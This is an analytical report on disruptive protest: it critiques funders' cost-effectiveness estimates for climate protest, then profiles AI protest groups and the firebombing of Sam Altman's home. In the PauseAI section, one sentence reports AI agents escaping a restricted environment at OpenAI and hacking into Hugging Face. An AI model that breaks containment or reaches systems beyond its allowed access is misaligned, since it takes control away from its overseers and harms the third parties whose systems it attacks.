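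The evidence that disruptive protest increases support for moderate groups is much weaker than protest funders suggest. It comes mainly from two experiments and one British survey, and at least one later experiment contradicts it. Researchers also disagree about how disruptive protest affects support for policies. The effect seems to depend on how extreme the protest is and whether the policy is the one the protesters demanded. In Germany, the reputation of the whole climate movement fell sharply while activists were blocking roads, but no study has established how much of that fall the blockades caused.

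Researchers' links to activism do not explain the disagreement. Kenward and Social Change Lab had ties to the movement and reported mostly favourable results, but they also published unfavourable ones. Brehm and Gruhl, who worked at universities, found that protest increased concern. Selective citation is a more serious problem. A funder can cite the survey on Friends of the Earth without mentioning the contrary evidence, and a critic can do the same with the Annenberg survey.

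Expert opinion cannot fill the gaps. The Climate Emergency Fund reports that social movement scholars surveyed by Apollo Academic Surveys named "the strategic use of nonviolent disruptive tactics" as the most important factor in a movement's success, but success need not depend on popularity. Young and Thomas-Walters (2024), in *What the climate movement's debate about disruption gets wrong*, argue that the public's reaction matters less than whether a tactic disrupts the people who make decisions. If they are right, even a perfect opinion study would not measure the main effect of disruptive protest.

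None of these studies followed the same people through months of repeated disruption while comparing them with similar people who saw none. Such a study would be difficult, because almost everyone in a country sees the same news. None of the studies compared a disruptive campaign with a lawful one that had the same budget and demand, which is the choice a donor faces. Most also measured only what people said. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, have begun to study donations to climate action, but it remains unknown whether the extra sympathy for Friends of the Earth in November 2022 brought the charity any members or money.

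## Claims that protest funding is cost-effective

The Climate Emergency Fund compares protest grants with gifts to ordinary climate charities by the metric tons of carbon dioxide prevented per dollar, and concludes that funding disruptive protest is "arguably the most cost-effective way to fight the climate crisis". To calculate this figure, it multiplies the emissions that a policy should prevent by an attribution share (the fraction of the credit it assigns to a protest group) and divides by the money spent.

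The fund's usual comparison is with Clean Air Task Force, an American charity that lobbies for neglected low-carbon technologies. Citing Founders Pledge, which researches charities for donors, the fund says Clean Air Task Force prevented between 0.1 and 1 ton per dollar in 2018.

### The Just Stop Oil estimate

The fund's highest-profile estimate concerns Labour's ban on new North Sea licences. It starts with an analysis by the British regulator, which suggests that more than 16 billion barrels of oil may remain, including 2 billion that companies have already discovered. The fund assumes that without the ban, companies would have found about 4 billion barrels worth extracting. At 0.43 tons of carbon dioxide per barrel, that is 1.72 billion tons. The fund credits Just Stop Oil with 10% of this, or 172 million tons. Dividing by the $6.3 million the group spent gives 27.3 tons per dollar.

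The arithmetic is correct, but the result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes three of them, one after another, using illustrative values that nobody has measured.

| Assumption | Tons per dollar |
|---|---|
| The fund's own inputs | 27.3 |
| Just Stop Oil deserves 1% of the credit | 2.7 |
| Other producers also replace 80% of the oil | 0.55 |
| The policy also has only a 50% chance of lasting | 0.27 |

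The last figure is about a hundredth of the fund's and falls inside the range it quotes for Clean Air Task Force.

A much lower credit share is reasonable because Labour had several other reasons to make its pledge. Credit is also a poor measure of the protests' effect, which depends on what would have happened without them. If Labour would have adopted the same policy anyway, the protests kept no oil in the ground, however much they contributed to the debate. A 1% share could be read as a one-in-a-hundred chance that Labour would not have adopted the policy without the protests.

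The fund does not account for oil from elsewhere replacing British oil. When Britain produces less, its drivers can buy imported fuel, and producers elsewhere may pump more. The climate benefits only to the extent that the world burns less fuel. The fund also assumes the ban is permanent, although two opposition parties have promised to overturn it. Its figure of 4 billion barrels may also be too high, since existing licences already cover most of the oil and gas that remains to be produced.

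Stein and Huynh (2021), in *Fighting Climate Change with Progressive Activism in the US*, quote a Founders Pledge estimate for Clean Air Task Force that is more favourable than the one the fund used. It is $0.29 per ton, or about 3.4 tons per dollar, with a range from $0.03 to $5.50 per ton. Against that figure, the fund's estimate for Just Stop Oil is eight times better than the charity's, compared with at least 27 times better in the fund's own comparison. The illustrative 0.27 tons per dollar would be near the least cost-effective end of the charity's range.

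An earlier edition of the Climate Emergency Fund's case statement led with Insulate Britain, a smaller example than Just Stop Oil. Insulate Britain spent $175,000 in 2021 and 2022. The Conservative government later announced a $1.2 billion insulation scheme, which officials expected to prevent 650,000 tons of emissions by 2032. The fund put the return at 3.45 tons per dollar, which gives the protesters essentially all the credit for the scheme. It used a "pessimistic" 10% share of the credit only when calculating how much government spending each dollar had produced. The same share would cut the emissions estimate to about 0.35 tons per dollar, no better than Clean Air Task Force. Even 10% may be generous, because by April 2022 the public saw insulation as the best way to reduce Britain's dependence on Russian gas.

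### The campaign against Joe Manchin

Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, spent months blocking President Biden's main climate legislation. Groups supported by the Climate Emergency Fund pursued him at his houseboat in a Washington marina, at his Maserati and at a West Virginia coal plant, and planned a protest at the Congressional Baseball Game. The campaign involved about 800 people and cost the fund roughly $200,000. Manchin then agreed to support what became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which set aside $369 billion for energy and climate programmes.

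Researchers projected that the Act would cut emissions by at least 6.5 billion tons over a decade. The fund assigns the protests 0.1% of the credit, or 6.5 million tons, and calculates a reduction of 32.5 tons per dollar.

The fund believes the pressure was "instrumental", but its evidence is mostly timing. Manchin announced his support the night before the baseball protest, "possibly out of fear of enduring another negative media cycle". So the protest itself can't have changed his mind, though the prospect of it might have. The fund also notes that by August 2022 polls showed he was the least popular politician in the country. But senators are elected by their own states, and national anger might not much worry one from a coal state. The fund calls the final law a compromise version of Biden's original plan, so changes to the bill could also explain his vote.

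The fund's figures for press coverage are inconsistent too. Its chart shows 263 news stories about the protests, but the fund claims over 1,500 mentions in the accompanying text.

The fund's estimate for another group suggests how it may have chosen the 0.1% share. The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, spent about $37 million between 2018 and 2022. The fund gives it 20% of the credit for the Act, which works out to 35.1 tons per dollar. The two groups' results are similar because the fund gives each about 0.5% of the credit for every $1 million spent. At that rate, about $200 million of campaigning would use up all the credit, leaving none for voters, officials or the legislators who wrote the Act.

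The Act was so large that giving the protests even a tiny share of the credit for it makes them look very cost-effective. They would match the top of Clean Air Task Force's range with 0.003% of the credit. The values in the next table are again illustrative.

| Credit given to the protests | All projected cuts happen | Half of them happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32.5 tons per dollar | 16.3 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
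| 0.001% | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Nobody can tell a 0.1% influence from a 0.001% influence by studying one senator's decision. The protests may even have made him more stubborn. If they lowered the Act's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point, then by the same arithmetic each dollar added 32.5 tons to expected emissions. Still, the campaign targeted a single vote that was holding up an enormous law, so a small chance of changing it was worth a lot.

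### Federal wins after Biden

The projection of 6.5 billion tons dates from August 2022, and the cuts depend on the Act staying in force for the following decade. The fund warns in the latest edition of its case statement that the US government now aims to "roll back thirty years of environmental legislation across the board", but the fund still counts all 6.5 billion tons. If the government succeeds even partly, the estimates for Sunrise and the Manchin protests must fall in proportion.

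The fund also credits Climate Defiance with a "major role" in the Biden administration's decision in January 2024 to pause approvals of new plants for exporting liquefied natural gas. The group had repeatedly confronted members of the administration and disrupted the White House Correspondents' Dinner in 2023. According to the fund, the planned plants on the Gulf Coast would have caused annual emissions nearly as large as the European Union's.

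That comparison shows the effect if every plant opened and ran, but the administration had only paused approvals of new ones. If a later president resumes approvals, the benefit shrinks to the emissions avoided during the delay. The fund describes the present government as wanting to "supercharge" fossil fuel extraction, so it has little reason to expect a lasting pause. It gives no estimate of tons per dollar for this campaign. The pause also came at the start of an election year, when Biden had his own reasons to court voters who cared about the climate.

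A change of president threatens some of the fund's other American examples less. New York State and Washington, DC, restricted gas in new buildings through their own laws, which a president cannot simply withdraw. For a donor who needs a policy to last for decades, a smaller state law may be worth more than a federal announcement.

### Giving Green's model

The fund also tells donors that Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, found that a dollar spent on protest could prevent 6 tons of emissions. The figure comes from the model that Stein and Huynh built in 2021, while Congress was still debating Biden's legislation.

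Stein and Huynh considered two kinds of law. For an ambitious progressive law, they used a draft of Biden's budget bill, which they expected to prevent 3.2 billion tons of emissions between 2022 and 2030. For a modest bipartisan law, they used an infrastructure bill, which they expected to prevent 160 million tons. They then estimated how many percentage points activism changed each law's chance of passing by.

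| Scenario | Progressive law | Bipartisan law | Tons prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pessimistic | +0.5 | −5 | −0.96 |
| Pessimistic | +0.5 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Realistic | +5 | +1 | 6.70 |
| Optimistic | +10 | +5 | 13.72 |

In the realistic case, a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of preventing 3.2 billion tons of emissions counts as 160 million tons prevented. The bipartisan law adds only about 4 million tons, even after the estimate is adjusted because such bills come up more often. Stein and Huynh divided the total by the Sunrise Movement's income from 2015 to 2020, which was about $24.5 million, judging from their results.

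This method is better than assigning credit after a victory, because it estimates how much activism changed the odds and allows for the possibility that activism does harm. In the very pessimistic scenario, which Stein and Huynh considered highly unlikely, activists make a bipartisan compromise less likely and emissions rise. When they ran the model with a range of values for each input, the median was 4.3 tons per dollar and about 6% of the results were negative.

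But the five-point effect is a judgement informed by interviews with policy insiders, and Stein and Huynh call such inputs "highly subjective". Reducing it to half a point raises the cost from $0.15 to $1.23 per ton. In the model, a single proposal, a programme to encourage clean electricity, also accounted for 92% of the progressive law's expected emissions cuts.

Their conclusion was more cautious than the fund's use of it. They thought activism might be "nearly as effective" as Clean Air Task Force. Later in 2021, Giving Green dropped the Sunrise Movement's educational arm from its list of top charities and recommended no American activist group. It still thought Sunrise's past work had been extremely cost-effective, but was unsure what the group would do next or whether it could use more money well. It recommended Clean Air Task Force, but described its own estimates for policy groups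 as "a very imprecise signal". In the summary now on its website, *Activism* (2021), Giving Green warns that the analysis may be out of date.

### The claim of a 6 to 12 times advantage

The fund's other outside source is *Protest movements could be more effective than the best charities*, an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review by James Ozden of Social Change Lab. He reported that Extinction Rebellion had prevented 13 tons of emissions per pound, making it 12 times as cost-effective as Clean Air Task Force, and that Sunrise had prevented about 5 tons per dollar, making it 6 times as cost-effective. The Sunrise figure came from Giving Green, so it is not independent confirmation of Giving Green's work. If Clean Air Task Force prevents 3.4 tons per dollar, as the Founders Pledge estimate implies, Sunrise is about 1.5 times as cost-effective rather than 6.

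The Extinction Rebellion figure grew out of Ozden's *A case for nonviolent protest* (2021), which looked at changes in British climate targets and spending after the group launched and estimated its contribution to each. His largest estimate concerned local councils, many of which had brought their net zero dates forward from 2050 to 2030. He gave Extinction Rebellion between 10% and 50% of the credit and assumed that half of these councils would reach net zero by 2040. He then divided the resulting emissions savings by the group's spending up to May 2019, roughly £500,000, leaving out the value of its volunteers' unpaid work.

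This estimate assumes that councils will partly meet their targets, but a target prevents no emissions until the council acts on it. Ozden, who had worked for Extinction Rebellion and a related animal rights group, warned readers about his likely bias and said he was 60% confident in the result. His 90% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 32 times the cost-effectiveness of Clean Air Task Force, so protest could have been less cost-effective.

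Ozden's first median estimate, in November 2021, was 16 tons per pound. By July 2022 Social Change Lab had cut it to 8, with a range from 0.1 to 71, and called it "our most uncertain finding". The fund still quotes the advantage of 6 to 12 times in its latest case statement, without mentioning the revision.

The fund also presents the article as evidence about "giving to" Extinction Rebellion or Sunrise. But Ozden had said in his 2021 paper that he was not proposing donations to large, established movements such as Extinction Rebellion. He was interested in groups less than a year or two old.

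### Past success and the next dollar

All these estimates divide a group's achievements by its whole budget, which gives the average return on past spending. A new donor needs to know the marginal return, meaning what an additional donation would achieve. The two can differ greatly, because the first £50,000 may allow a movement to launch, while the same sum given after it becomes famous may pay for work that its supporters would have funded anyway.

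The head of climate work at Founders Pledge raised this objection to Giving Green's original recommendation of Sunrise. In a reply to *Why I'm concerned about Giving Green*, he argued that Sunrise might have been "a great philanthropic bet 4 years ago" but that its funding had since grown about 40-fold. American foundations were by then giving around $100 million a year to public engagement on climate, over a quarter of their US climate spending. That category is much broader than disruptive protest, so the figure does not show that blockades were well funded. He also thought there was a significant chance that further donations would do harm by making climate policy more partisan.

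His organisation had recommended Clean Air Task Force, so he was defending a rival recommendation. But he also called the cost-effectiveness models for such charities "clearly wrong" and said his confidence came from the research behind them. A ratio between a protest estimate and a lobbying estimate therefore combines two very uncertain numbers.

The choice of examples makes protest look more cost-effective. The fund publishes detailed estimates for only a handful of campaigns, all of which preceded a policy it wanted. The estimates leave out groups that spent their grants and changed nothing. The fund also counts as a victory an announcement by Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport that it would ban private jets "as soon as 2025", but does not say whether the ban took effect.

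The cost estimate is also incomplete. Just Stop Oil's $6.3 million excludes police time, drivers' losses, volunteers' labour and years spent in prison. The M25 protest alone cost the Metropolitan Police about a fifth of what the group spent in more than two years. Protest would still look cost-effective with such costs added if each dollar averted 27 tons, but they would matter if the true figure were closer to 0.3. Other harms are harder to price, such as new laws that restrict every protest group and any public backlash against climate policy.

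### Can a few large wins pay for the failures?

Defenders of protest funding accept that most groups achieve little. Ozden, in *How effective are protests?*, calls protest "massively hits-based" and, like the fund, compares paying for it to venture capital. On this view, funding protest is worthwhile even if most grants fail and nobody can predict which will succeed, as long as the rare large wins make up for the failures.

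One very successful grant could make a whole portfolio cost-effective, even if the other grants fail. The Climate Emergency Fund's own figures provide an example. The fund has granted $22.5 million since 2019, including at least $1 million to help start Just Stop Oil. If that $1 million prevented 27.3 tons of emissions per dollar, it prevented about 27 million tons in total. Even if every other grant achieved nothing, the whole portfolio would have prevented 1.2 tons per dollar, which is above the fund's range for Clean Air Task Force.

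With the illustrative inputs used earlier, the same $1 million prevents about 270,000 tons, and the portfolio's return falls to 0.012 tons per dollar. The fund would need more than eight successes of that size to reach even 0.1 tons per dollar. Funding many grants can make up for the ones that fail, but the portfolio's return will still be overstated if the estimate for the successful grant is too high.

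Venture capitalists also learn what their stake in a company was worth when it is sold, whereas protest funders have to estimate the value of each success, usually while appealing for more money. Ozden himself hesitated to recommend particular climate or animal rights groups because he was unsure what made movements succeed. He preferred to support training, research and organisations that help new movements start.

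To test the portfolio argument, the fund would have to publish every grant, including the failures, with its date, size and policy demand. Before each campaign, it could record how likely it thought the policy was with and without the protest. Independent researchers could then judge the outcomes several years later, deducting for policies that governments had reversed and emissions that had moved elsewhere. The fund's existing grades are little help because most grantees receive high ones, which is odd if most grants are expected to fail.

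The fund says it has had to turn away "many promising grantees" for lack of money, and its records of them may offer the most useful comparison. If it tracked those groups as closely as the ones it funded, donors could see how many launched anyway, how large they grew and whether they won anything.

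## AI protest groups and their donors

AI protest groups are too new for anyone to estimate what a dollar given to them has achieved. The oldest of the four best-known groups, PauseAI, started in May 2023, and the newest, Pull the Plug, launched in January 2026. All four object to the race to build frontier AI, the most capable systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they differ over what to demand and whether to break the law.

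| Group | Main demand | Methods | Reported size | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause in frontier AI development | Lawful marches, leaflets, lobbying | Groups in 17 countries | Future of Life Institute is the largest funder |
| Stop AI | A permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses humans | Blockades and other civil disobedience | About 20 people at a 2026 press conference | Unclear |
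| Stop the AI Race | A promise from each lab's chief executive to pause if all the others do | Marches | About 400 marchers in July 2026 | Unclear |
| Pull the Plug | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Interrupting events, marches | About 300 members | An anonymous donor who works in the AI industry |

The sizes are not comparable, because people can march without joining a group. But even the largest is far smaller than Extinction Rebellion's numbers in 2019, when police arrested more than 1,100 people in London in April alone.

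### PauseAI and its rule against lawbreaking

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traces the group's name to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In it, the institute asked AI companies to pause further development.

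PauseAI Global and PauseAI US are separate organisations. Maxime Fournes, a mathematician and engineer, is chief executive of PauseAI Global, a confederation of campaign groups. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US from Berkeley, California. Donors have to choose between them because a gift to one does not automatically reach the other. The public is less likely to notice the difference, so a scandal at either would probably hurt both.

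Elmore vets volunteers and tightly controls her group's messaging so that nobody associates the group with extreme views. She also enforces its ban on lawbreaking. She told Goldman that when two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, pushed for civil disobedience, "I kicked them out." Extinction Rebellion had no such power over the activists who climbed onto the train at Canning Town. But expelled activists can still protest, and in 2024 Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI.

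PauseAI grew quickly in the late summer of 2026, after two news stories. First, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a restricted environment at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". After the hack, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week, and they reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a Guardian report republished by Formosa Deportiva.

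Signing up takes little effort, and many of those 681 people may never have attended an event. But PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. Joseph Miller, who suspended his doctoral studies at Oxford to run the British branch, said handing out leaflets in Brixton had never been easier. People told him they were worried about cognitive decline in schools and sloppy office work, and young people were more likely to mention extinction.

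PauseAI did not need disruption to attract these volunteers, because the AI companies' own accidents had already put the issue in the news. Climate activists had blocked roads to get that kind of coverage. The increase in volunteers may therefore fade as news coverage declines.

### Stop AI's blockades and trial

Stop AI calls nonviolent resistance "the only answer". Morgan (2026), profiling the group for UnHerd, describes activists blocking the entrances to office buildings and chaining doors shut.

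On 22 February 2025, Stop AI activists chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the pavement nearby, but they refused. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher now aged 69, later stood trial. She argued necessity, the defence that breaking the law was justified to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her. In June 2026 a jury rejected the defence and convicted her of four offences, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*.

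All four counts were misdemeanours, the less serious class of American crime. The judge dismissed one, interfering with a business, because of free speech concerns, according to Kaufmyn's lawyer. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she was due to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she could pay off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. British courts gave the M25 organisers years in prison, but their protest did far more harm than her blockade.

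Kaufmyn entered jail on 14 August. Supporters described her as the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI, and she appears to be the first to serve a sentence for it. Reichstadter had been held in the same county's jail in December 2025, before any trial, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn had already spent short periods in jail over nuclear disarmament and other causes, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*, so her willingness to go back is a poor guide to how many new recruits would accept arrest.

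Police have arrested several Stop AI members since 2024, and Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. According to Morgan, Reichstadter was still awaiting trial in February 2026 over protests at OpenAI.

Stop AI wanted a trial partly for the publicity. In November 2025 an investigator for its defence walked on stage during a public interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena. The group said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction. The subpoena made national news, but the jurors sided with the prosecution, and Kaufmyn said the verdict left her "disappointed in humans".

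Reichstadter began his best-known protest, a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, on 1 September 2025. The protest is often linked to Stop AI, but Morgan reports that he had left the group in August during internal disputes. The strike attracted press coverage and inspired Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, to start his own outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and neither company responded.

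In November Kirchner, the other founder, fell out with the group. Its members had elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction because people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner was apparently frustrated that the group was softening its message. Goldman reports that Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall during a dispute in which he also suggested abandoning nonviolence, and that he then disappeared.

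Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the company told its employees to shelter in place. He was still missing in April 2026, and no court had tested the allegations. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence.

The group remains small. Five people shared its leadership in April 2026, and about 20 protesters attended the press conference where it announced Kaufmyn's sentence. Its organisers have started demonstrating at San Francisco's City Hall because they think legislators will have to stop the companies.

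Students have also risked arrest. On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn entered jail, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Kaufmyn's conviction two months earlier had not deterred them, though they may not have known about it.

### Stop the AI Race

Trazzi went on to lead Stop the AI Race, whose only demand is that the chief executive of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. The condition answers a common objection to pausing, that competitors will overtake a company that stops alone. It also makes the commitment easier to make, since an executive who agrees doesn't have to do anything until the other labs meet the condition.

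The group points to a January 2026 interview in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" when asked about a collective pause. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reports that by July the companies had not responded directly to the demand. Hassabis's brief answer is far from the public commitment the group wants, because it does not settle what would count as a credible pause or who would check it.

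Trazzi counted nearly 200 people at the group's San Francisco march in March 2026 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the turnout at "between a few dozen and a couple hundred". The marchers were mostly men and nearly all white, and many of their signs made sense only to people who already followed AI. About 400 people, including AI workers and students, joined the next march on 11 July. Some protested about rents, job losses and the environment as well as extinction.

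Stop the AI Race has brought together groups that disagree about breaking the law. Elmore spoke at the March protest, and Stop AI took part even though she had expelled its founders from PauseAI. Both could join because a lawful march did not require either to change its tactics.

### Pull the Plug

The British group Pull the Plug is closer to the climate movement. Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, started it with Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI should be developed. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* argues that these assemblies would probably have little influence, since Britain and the United States do not yet have even basic AI regulation.

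Pull the Plug first appeared in public in early 2026, when it organised a march past AI companies' offices in London with PauseAI. Transformer reports an estimate of 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion event afterwards. PauseAI's London protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. Pull the Plug helped bring in people with other concerns, including illustrators who accused AI companies of stealing their work. Many of the people Transformer interviewed had not followed that week's main AI news, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

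The group also interrupts events. In September 2026 one of its members stood on a chair at a London AI conference and told the audience that, in the worst case, "we are all being led into a disaster". A video of the interruption received 153,000 likes on Instagram and drew the attention of the Washington Post. Soon afterwards a small group disrupted a London dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Two of them unfurled a banner and shouted while a third filmed them. The third was Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before.

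These actions are more like Climate Defiance's interruptions of American politicians than like a road blockade. They inconvenience people in the industry but have little effect on bystanders. The conference clip reached a large audience, but likes do not measure how many people it persuaded or how many would join a protest.

Fournes has marched with Pull the Plug, but he told the Guardian that direct action was "extremely counterproductive" because the public would react against it and AI labs could dismiss the whole movement as criminals. Neither he nor Pull the Plug has yet run a campaign long enough to test this prediction about public opinion.

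### Links to climate protest

Pull the Plug has the closest personal ties to disruptive climate protest. Some of its activists came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and one person involved in the Nvidia protest had glued herself to roads. Lurken's influence also shows in the group's central demand for binding citizens' assemblies. Extinction Rebellion made the same demand but never won it.

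Reichstadter came from climate protest too. In April 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike outside the office of Miami-Dade County's mayor, and he used the same tactic against Anthropic three years later. He also had other causes, and in June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Morgan compares Stop AI's civil disobedience to Extinction Rebellion's and Just Stop Oil's. But sit-ins and blockades are much older than any of these groups, so similar tactics alone do not show that Stop AI copied the climate movement.

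Other organisers came from different backgrounds. Trazzi had worked in AI research, Miller was studying AI safety, and Elmore came from a think tank concerned with wild animal welfare. Kaufmyn had been a college professor and union organiser. Some of the movement's leaders and ideas came from climate protest, but many of the other leaders joined because they were worried about AI itself.

Some organisations now work on both climate and AI. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres across Britain, supported the London march. Social Change Lab, which studies climate protest, now also studies public attitudes to AI, and found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* lists Sunrise Movement meetings alongside those of Stop AI.

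Data centres are the clearest common ground between climate and AI protesters because they use large amounts of electricity and water. The charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland usually campaigns for green belt land, but its supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Its supporters study cooling systems and file freedom of information requests rather than block roads. Fournes says data centres give the movement a "concrete object of protest". Protesting against them also avoids the problem Extinction Rebellion had at Canning Town, where the target contradicted the message.

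Data centres and other AI sites have also been attacked. Far-left or anarchist groups in France and Germany have claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure, citing climate and AI. In Montreal, vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI research institute, and at a nearby software company. The Guardian's account does not link any of these attacks to PauseAI, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race or Pull the Plug.

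### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious attack came early on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home and set fire to an outer gate. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. They say that within an hour he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt, and officials have not said whether Altman was at home.

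Police arrested Moreno-Gama outside the headquarters. They say he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and writings hostile to AI, according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026). Prosecutors also describe a document that listed AI executives' names and addresses. Authorities say he wrote in it that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he "must lead by example", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

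California prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, along with attempted arson and other offences. Those charges carry penalties of 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors separately charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

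His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best". She says he has autism and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of standing trial. Ward was not pursuing this then. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

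Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a young woman phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout for him, and that investigators were trying to identify her in June. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since she might have known nothing about the attack.

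The federal prosecutor Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Newsmax left out this condition, which matters to protest funders as well as to the defendant because President Trump told investigators in a 2025 memorandum to look at who finances political violence.

### Membership, contact and responsibility

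PauseAI and Stop AI both say that Moreno-Gama was never a member, but he had been in contact with both through their public online forums. He joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

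Many campaigners could have written that sentence about a petition, although it looks sinister after a firebombing. Elmore said he had never gone further in PauseAI's process for new volunteers or held an official role. She also said that PauseAI US organised in different channels.

His contact with Stop AI was briefer but contained a clearer warning sign. The group says that several months before the attack, he joined its forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone firmly told him it would. Stop AI had good reason to show that it had acted properly, but its account also shows that someone there saw the question.

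PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", along with all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack. There is no public evidence that anyone at PauseAI or Stop AI encouraged it or knew about it beforehand. Even if Moreno-Gama carried it out, his use of their forums would not make them responsible.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, accepts that Elmore never advocated violence but argues that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose". The argument is plausible, especially for a group whose supporters have chanted "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". But a single case can't show how often such warnings lead to violence. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, it is harder to know how he would have behaved without the warnings.

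Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups. He thinks ignoring people's concerns about AI can push some of them towards extreme behaviour. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". That may be true, but Moreno-Gama had found two nonviolent groups before the attack.

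Kirchner's alleged threats are a harder problem for Stop AI because he had helped found the group and shape its strategy, whereas anyone could join its forum. Stop AI removed him, and nothing suggests that he and Moreno-Gama acted together. Still, a donor assessing the group's commitment to nonviolence would learn more from how it handled Kirchner than from its brief exchange with Moreno-Gama.

### Who pays for AI protest

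The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, according to Goldman, who does not say how much it gives. Without that amount and PauseAI's total budget, a donor cannot tell whether the group could survive losing the institute's support. Goldman does not name a funder for Stop AI.

Pull the Plug's organisers told the Guardian that an anonymous person who works in the AI industry backs the group. The Guardian also reported that tech insiders fund several other campaigns against the rapid development of AI. Such donors may know more about the dangers than the public does, and may have good reason to fear losing their jobs if they were named. But anonymity prevents other activists from checking whether a donor has a financial interest in slowing a competitor. There is no evidence that Pull the Plug's backer has such an interest.

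Aileen Getty and the other founders of the Climate Emergency Fund identified themselves publicly, and the fund's anonymous donors did not deal directly with protest groups. Pull the Plug, by contrast, appears to depend on one donor whose identity only its organisers know. If that donor changed their mind or changed employers, the support could end without warning.

Known institutional funding for AI protest goes to the more cautious groups. The Future of Life Institute supports a group that forbids lawbreaking, whereas the Climate Emergency Fund has required disruption of the groups it funds since 2022. Donors who want to fund more confrontational AI protest have fewer established channels.

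The groups' own appeals for money cannot fill the gaps. Donors can learn from them which groups want money and what for, but the appeals are more like grant applications than independent assessments. Few groups would volunteer the details of an internal dispute or a failed campaign.

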